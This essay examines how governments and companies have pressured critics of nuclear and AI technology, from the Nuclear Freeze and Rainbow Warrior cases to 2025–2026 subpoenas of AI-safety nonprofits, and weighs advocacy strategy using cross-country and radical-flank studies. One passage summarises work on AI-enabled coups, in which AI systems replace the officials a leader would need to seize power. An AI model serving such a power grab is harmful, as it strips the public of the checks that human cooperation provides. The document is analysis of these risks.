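The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the early 1980s called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982 President Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement. Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, published in *Reader's Digest*, had already claimed that people who wanted to promote Communist tyranny had "penetrated, manipulated and distorted" the movement. Inside the White House, deGraffenreid's *Presidential Press Conference* (1983) defended Reagan's statement as careful and limited but recommended that he say no more about it.

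A March 1983 FBI report, printed in the Congressional Record (1983), found a real Soviet operation. The KGB had asked its contacts to report on peace meetings and help plan demonstrations. The US Peace Council, led largely by members of a Communist party that took Soviet money, had a seat on the executive committee for a huge rally in New York on June 12, 1982. The Council pushed for the rally to protest only American weapons, and the committee compromised by making those weapons the main target.

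But the FBI didn't believe that the Soviets had "achieved a dominant role" in the movement or directly controlled it. The bureau judged that the overwhelming majority of the nearly one million people at the rally belonged to independent groups and had legitimate concerns about nuclear weapons. It also admitted that Soviet influence was hard to measure among people who already held the views Moscow wanted to encourage. Even so, the FBI had much stronger evidence of foreign direction than the lawmakers who asked for investigations of data-center opponents in 2026 have made public.

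The accusation damaged the campaign's reputation but did not take away any of its legal rights. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. No freeze followed, although in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

France treated its critics far more brutally. On July 10, 1985, agents of its foreign intelligence service sank Greenpeace's ship, the Rainbow Warrior, in Auckland harbor, killing the photographer Fernando Pereira. The ship was about to lead a protest at Moruroa, the Pacific atoll where France tested nuclear weapons. After weeks of denials, the French government admitted responsibility in September, and the defense minister resigned.

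The bombing killed a Greenpeace crew member and sank the group's ship, and Greenpeace later won about $8 million from France in arbitration. French testing continued with interruptions until it ended permanently in January 1996. France regarded its nuclear deterrent as the basis of its independence, and the agency that planted the bombs was part of the same state that ran the tests. The bombing was not a response to violence, since Greenpeace's protests were nonviolent, nor was it part of a wider French campaign against environmental groups.

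### Research on crackdowns across countries

These cases are famous partly because governments behaved badly in them, so they can't show how often governments mistreat critics of a strategic technology. Studies that cover many countries are better evidence of general patterns, although they weren't designed to test the effect of a technology.

*Hands Off My Regime!* (Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, 2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign funding of civil society groups between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to adopt such a law, especially after a competitive election. The researchers argue that governments see foreign-funded groups as helping their opponents, and restrict these groups after winning a close election. The laws affect groups with many different causes, which supports the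 view that governments are hostile to critics in general rather than only to critics of a strategic technology. The sample left out rich countries, so the study is weak evidence about what the United States will do.

Suparna Chaudhry's *The Assault on Civil Society* (2022) used data on all countries from 1990 to 2013 and found that states tended to use violence against immediate threats, such as protests, and administrative restrictions against longer-term ones, such as groups that might influence elections. These restrictions include barriers to registration, funding and advocacy. They take time to work but attract less attention than violence, which can create sympathy for its victims and expose officials to prosecution.

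By that logic, a policy institute or a campaign against AI money in politics should worry more about its tax status than about the police, while people at a blockade should worry about arrest. Because Chaudhry's theory is about the kind of threat a group presents rather than the issue it works on, it helps predict what form pressure would take, but not whether AI groups would face more of it than others.

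In a later study, *NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses*, Chaudhry and Andrew Heiss found that restrictive laws did little to predict future repression, and that how governments actually treated NGOs was a better guide. A few enforcement cases against small charities under an existing foreign-agent rule may therefore be a stronger warning than a new rule.

Research on environmental disputes comes closest to testing whether economic dependence turns governments against critics. *Environmental Conflicts and Defenders* (Scheidel et al., 2020) analyzed 2,743 conflicts over projects such as mines and dams. Opponents faced criminal charges or similar measures in 20% of the cases and physical violence in 18%, and at least one opponent was killed in 13%. They helped to stop the project in 11%. These figures show that opposing a valuable project can be dangerous. However,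 the cases came from a public atlas to which activists and scholars had submitted them, so they may not be representative, and the study doesn't compare them with disputes in which little money was at stake. Among AI critics, data-center opponents have the most in common with these campaigners.

### Critics of concentrated power

A group that opposes concentrated power can quickly go from being useful to a government to being a threat to it. In early 2026, when the Trump administration was trying to remove Anthropic from federal agencies, officials might have been eager to read an antitrust group's report on the company's influence. If the group had then criticized the Pentagon for wanting to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance, it would have been attacking the government's own power.

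Most proposals from campaigns for a slowdown would give officials more authority, because they would have to license developers, inspect data centers and enforce a treaty. A government may like these new powers even if it hates the delay. Groups that want power to be widely shared offer no such benefit, because they want limits on officials as well as companies.

Sharing a government's distrust of AI companies does little to protect critics. Under the Trump administration, the Federal Trade Commission has investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also demanded records from Media Matters, a critic of Musk's X. One could test whether a government is defending companies' power or its own by comparing how it treats the same group after a report on a company and after a report on state surveillance.

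### If the state ran the frontier project

Some authors expect or want the American government to take charge of frontier AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it would do so by 2027 or 2028. He argued that startups couldn't protect their models from foreign spies, and said he would rather trust a chain of command bound by courts and a constitution than a few chief executives. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project for AI.

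In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a bid for American dominance in AI could provoke China to sabotage the American project. Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, tentatively argued in 2024 against having just one Western AI project, because it would concentrate too much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also from Forethought, explains how a leader could use such power to seize control. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a leader with AI systems that could do those jobs would need far fewer of them.

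Like the nuclear programs, a state-run AI project would be secret and would compete with rival countries. An outside evaluator would probably need a security clearance to test its models, and officials could revoke that clearance, as they did Oppenheimer's. Judges have been very reluctant to second-guess such decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. The government could classify test results that companies now publish, and California could hardly force a federal project to file safety reports. Critics would also lose the help they sometimes get from competition between companies, such as Anthropic's money for candidates who support regulation.

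Critics would also gain a few things. Congress could cut the project's budget or assign an inspector general to it. A company may exclude an evaluator because it dislikes her opinions, but the First Amendment would restrict a government agency that did the same.

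## How the risk shapes advocacy strategy

Some American nonprofits changed how they worked in late 2025 because they feared federal investigations. The clearest evidence comes from groups concerned with climate, immigration and civil rights. AI groups were nervous at the same time, but they were also worried about OpenAI, which had been serving subpoenas on its critics.

### Precautions in late 2025

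In October 2025, nonprofit leaders in the AI debate asked TechCrunch for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Their caution was a chilling effect only if they feared retaliation from officials, because the term refers to people giving up lawful speech or association for fear of official consequences.

Progressive groups took costlier precautions, plainly with the government in mind. In Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits*, several nonprofit staff members said encrypted messages had become normal, and many groups had hired more lawyers. A climate group was looking into moving money out of the country. An organization that lends its tax-exempt status to small projects was turning each project into a separate company, so that an investigation of one wouldn't bring down the rest.

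Waldman (2025) reports in *Green groups gird for life in Trump's crosshairs* that environmental groups began using burner phones on overseas trips and stopped carrying laptops across borders. None would discuss these steps on the record. Some didn't want to provoke the White House, and others didn't want to reveal their plans.

The groups were reacting to NSPM-7 and to a White House meeting on October 8, where Trump told law enforcement agencies to review two reports by conservative organizations. The reports linked climate campaigners and other left-leaning groups to antifa. Scott Walter, whose Capital Research Center produced one of them, told Talking Points Memo that it showed "a lot of smoke" but contained no evidence that prosecutors could use. He denied trying to suppress speech. A White House spokesperson told Waldman that left-wing organizations had fueled violent riots, but the White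 House offered no evidence that environmental groups had done so.

Most of these precautions take time and money but don't silence anyone. The Sierra Club and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, both attacked the administration by name in Waldman's article. Donors may have been more cautious. The leader of one national nonprofit told Talking Points Memo that foundations want to last, so they avoid attention just when their grantees need money. But the Hill-Snowdon Foundation was preparing grants for groups the administration was targeting.

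### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, California's frontier AI law. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI demanded all of his private communications about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode.

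Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

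OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit with Elon Musk over its nonprofit mission, and a party to a lawsuit can demand evidence from outsiders. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so a question about its funding was reasonable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also said that using a sheriff to serve the subpoena was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. In *OpenAI #15*, an account hostile to the company, thezvi concedes that many of Musk's lawsuits against it lacked merit.

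The breadth of the demands is harder to defend, because messages about a state safety bill have little obvious bearing on OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit. Johnston said he would gladly have told the company that Musk didn't fund him if it had asked. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Encode said it had no Musk funding and refused to hand over any documents. By October 10 it had heard nothing more.

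Calvin published his account that day, two days after the White House meeting on antifa. AI advocates who asked TechCrunch for anonymity the following week could have feared a subpoena from OpenAI, a government investigation, or both. Their requests are therefore good evidence of fear but weak evidence that the government caused it. The subpoenas fail the first test for disfavour because a private company sent them.

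They didn't silence Encode for long either. In February 2026, after a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, Calvin criticized the company again in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. Other groups may have kept quiet, but this is hard to detect because groups rarely announce that they have decided not to publish something.

### When speaking out pays

Suppose a group is deciding whether to criticize the government in public. Speaking adds a chance p of winning a policy change worth V to the group. It also brings a chance q of a reprisal that would cost the group L. If the group would be safe by staying silent, speaking pays when

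p × V > q × L

Suppose a group has a 3% chance of achieving a gain of 100 by speaking out, and a reprisal would mean a loss of 20. The expected gain is 3. If the chance of a reprisal is 10%, the expected loss is 2 and the group should speak. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 4 and it should stay quiet. The break-even point is a 15% chance of reprisal.

One group's silence can raise the risk for the others. Suppose officials have enough staff to pursue two groups a year and pick them at random from those that speak out:

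| Groups speaking out | Chance of reprisal for each | Expected loss | Does speaking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 14 | 0.143 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 13 | 0.154 | 3.1 | No |
| 10 | 0.200 | 4.0 | No |

If seven of the twenty groups go quiet, the other thirteen no longer have enough reason to speak, even though officials have become no more aggressive. Each additional group that drops out raises the risk for the rest. This is also a reason to issue joint statements, like the July 2026 letter to Congress about the Hugging Face breach.

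In practice, officials don't choose targets at random, and nobody knows the true value of q. An official can raise a group's estimate of q just by making a public threat, and a group that overestimates the danger will silence itself unnecessarily. Silence may not protect a group either, because investigators can reach it through its donors. L also varies widely between groups. A large foundation can absorb a legal bill that would close a group with three employees.

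AI groups can respond by finding audiences that make success likelier, or by reducing the chance and cost of a reprisal.

### Choosing allies and audiences

Working inside government or with officials has produced most of the movement's early results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with influencing Biden's AI order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Insiders avoid public fights but depend on officials who may leave or change their minds, as the repeal of Biden's order and the rejection of Collin Burns showed. PauseAI US organizer Felix de Simone also distrusts close ties to companies and says campaigners shouldn't let industry "set the narrative".

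National-security arguments can reach politicians who would ignore a protest. ControlAI's security-based appeal won signatures from several British parties. But American officials use the same argument to justify building AI faster than China and keeping their testing rules secret. People who worry about concentrated power also object that a government may want to control in secret a technology that the public regards as a weapon.

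Conservative allies offer some protection against the charge that AI safety is a left-wing cause. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face breach and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters agree, and people who like a message in a test may not act on it, for example by calling a senator.

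There seems to be room for such alliances. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, started from the observation that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. Humans First has organizers from both left and right, but David Sacks still attacked it. Some in the AI safety community also fear that everyday concerns will crowd out extreme risks. Alex McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, disagrees. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that people who worry about present problems can also "believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

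Encode won its biggest success, SB 53, in a state legislature, but the same work led OpenAI to demand Calvin's messages. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a year later the company was asking California to add rules to the law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in an article posted by Encode that strong state rules could help reverse public opposition to AI. Calvin replied that OpenAI had consistently tried to weaken both SB 53 and the stricter bill that preceded it. Federal preemption could also undo state victories.

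### Limiting the damage

Separate legal entities can stop one group's debts or legal troubles from affecting another. A note on PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* explains that PauseAI and PauseAI US have separate leaders and approaches. A commenter replied that the public won't notice the difference while the names are so similar. Each entity also needs its own accounts and board. Separation can even look like concealment, as it did when critics found Center for AI Safety employees behind Humans First.

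A group with several donors can survive the loss of one. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, including AI safety, raised about $240,000 in a year. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists nine funders. Small grants take time to win and report on, and a single donor such as Coefficient Giving can give a research group more than a hundred times as much. Having several donors also gives little protection if the same threat frightens all of them.

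Compliance work means keeping good records, following the lobbying limits and having a lawyer before trouble starts. Encode's formal reply to OpenAI is a small example. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, tells insiders to get legal advice before they speak. Some precautions, such as checking spam folders, take little effort. One nonprofit learned from a press release that a House committee had written to it, because the letter had gone to a junior employee's spam folder. But the executives who spoke to Talking Points Memo suspected that part of the plan was to wear them out. A small group that spends half its budget on lawyers can do much less campaigning, even if it is never investigated.

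Public rules of nonviolence help groups answer the accusation that critics encourage attacks. PauseAI also bans its members from all illegal activity. Such a ban also protects a group's tax status. Walter argued to Waldman that a charity can't take part in civil disobedience that breaks the law, even "blocking traffic for a few hours". But these limits make it harder to attract attention. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week, told Transformer that he had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. Groups also can't control everyone who shares their cause. Stop AI condemned violence after a threat, reportedly from one of its own senior members, led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices.

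### Experiments on radical flanks

Moderate groups worry that confrontational ones will discredit them. A damaged reputation would make it easier for officials to act against the whole movement. Sociologists call the effect of radical groups on moderate ones, whether good or bad, a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims and whether it used peaceful or radical tactics.

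In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 among people who had read about those tactics and 5.01 among those who had not. In the climate experiment, where radicals damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a different scale. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. The moderates apparently looked more reasonable by comparison.

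Radical tactics increased support for the moderates but reduced support for the radicals who used them. Radical aims alone did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment. By analogy, Stop AI's blockades might make a policy institute look reasonable, while Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban might make no difference.

The researchers warn that their design may favor a positive result, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. The moderates also faced no opponents who tried to tie them to the radicals, whereas AI groups do, as Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" shows.

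Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov polled 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, and chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link (p = 0.007).

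A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, and the study had no control group unexposed to the protests. The link to awareness suggests that the protests mattered, but closely following climate news might explain the changes on both measures. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies; the link was slightly negative but too weak to distinguish from chance.

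Other studies help separate the effects on a group, its allies and its cause:

- Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, by a team that included Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.
- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, showed 485 people a fake article about a British campus protest and 455 people one about American opponents of fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first study. In the second it only lowered support for the radicals.
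- Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics can alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no sign of harm to the wider climate movement.
- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, gives preliminary results from a randomized trial. It compared 2,573 people who had each read one real news article about disruptive protest with 649 who had not. Reading an article raised support for environmental policies by 3%, from a baseline of 47%, but cut the share who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5%, from 54%.

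Disruption tends to hurt the activists who use it and sometimes helps their moderate allies a little. It is unknown whether this holds for AI. Social Change Lab says there is almost no research on how to mobilize people around AI, and the experiment it has proposed would test messages rather than protests. It also suspects that radicals are more likely to help moderates (a "positive flank effect") in a large movement, where the public can easily tell the two apart. Few people could distinguish radical AI groups from moderate ones.

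The evidence from actual AI protests is anecdotal. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, spent 30 days on hunger strike and got plenty of press coverage, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). These experiments all measure public opinion, so they don't show whether a blockade makes police or prosecutors more suspicious of groups that took no part in it.

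### Whether caution keeps influence or surrenders it

The case for caution is that influence with officials takes years to build and one bad association can end it. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy quoted by Transformer, argues that a popular movement would confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals and risk tying serious organizations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Going public may also be ineffective. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about extinction have increased public interest in regulating AI, and contends that people don't react well to such warnings.

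The opposing view is that quiet groups are protecting influence they don't really have. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament said she agreed with the group but couldn't act without public support. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* urges advocates to address the general public, which it describes as receptive but largely unaware of recent progress in AI. Officials can also reverse concessions won in private with little political risk if voters never asked for them.

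PauseAI was raising money when it made this argument, and it has yet to show that it can supply the missing public pressure. It had raised about $600,000 since 2023, and 300 people attended the London protest that it called the largest yet on AI safety. Paying for publicity is quicker but feeds the accusation that donors manufacture the public's fears. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Meanwhile, political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology were calling such groups "doomers".

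In terms of the earlier sum, cautious advocates think that speaking out raises q more than p, while their critics think that silence reduces p almost to zero. Which side is right probably depends on whether a group has a realistic chance of influencing a decision soon. Calvin kept quiet about OpenAI's conduct while legislators were still negotiating SB 53, because he didn't want a fight with the company to distract from the bill. He went public within two weeks of the governor's signature. His silence protected a bill that was close to passing, and he knew when he would be able to speak. A group with no bill to protect and no date for speaking up gains much less from staying quiet.
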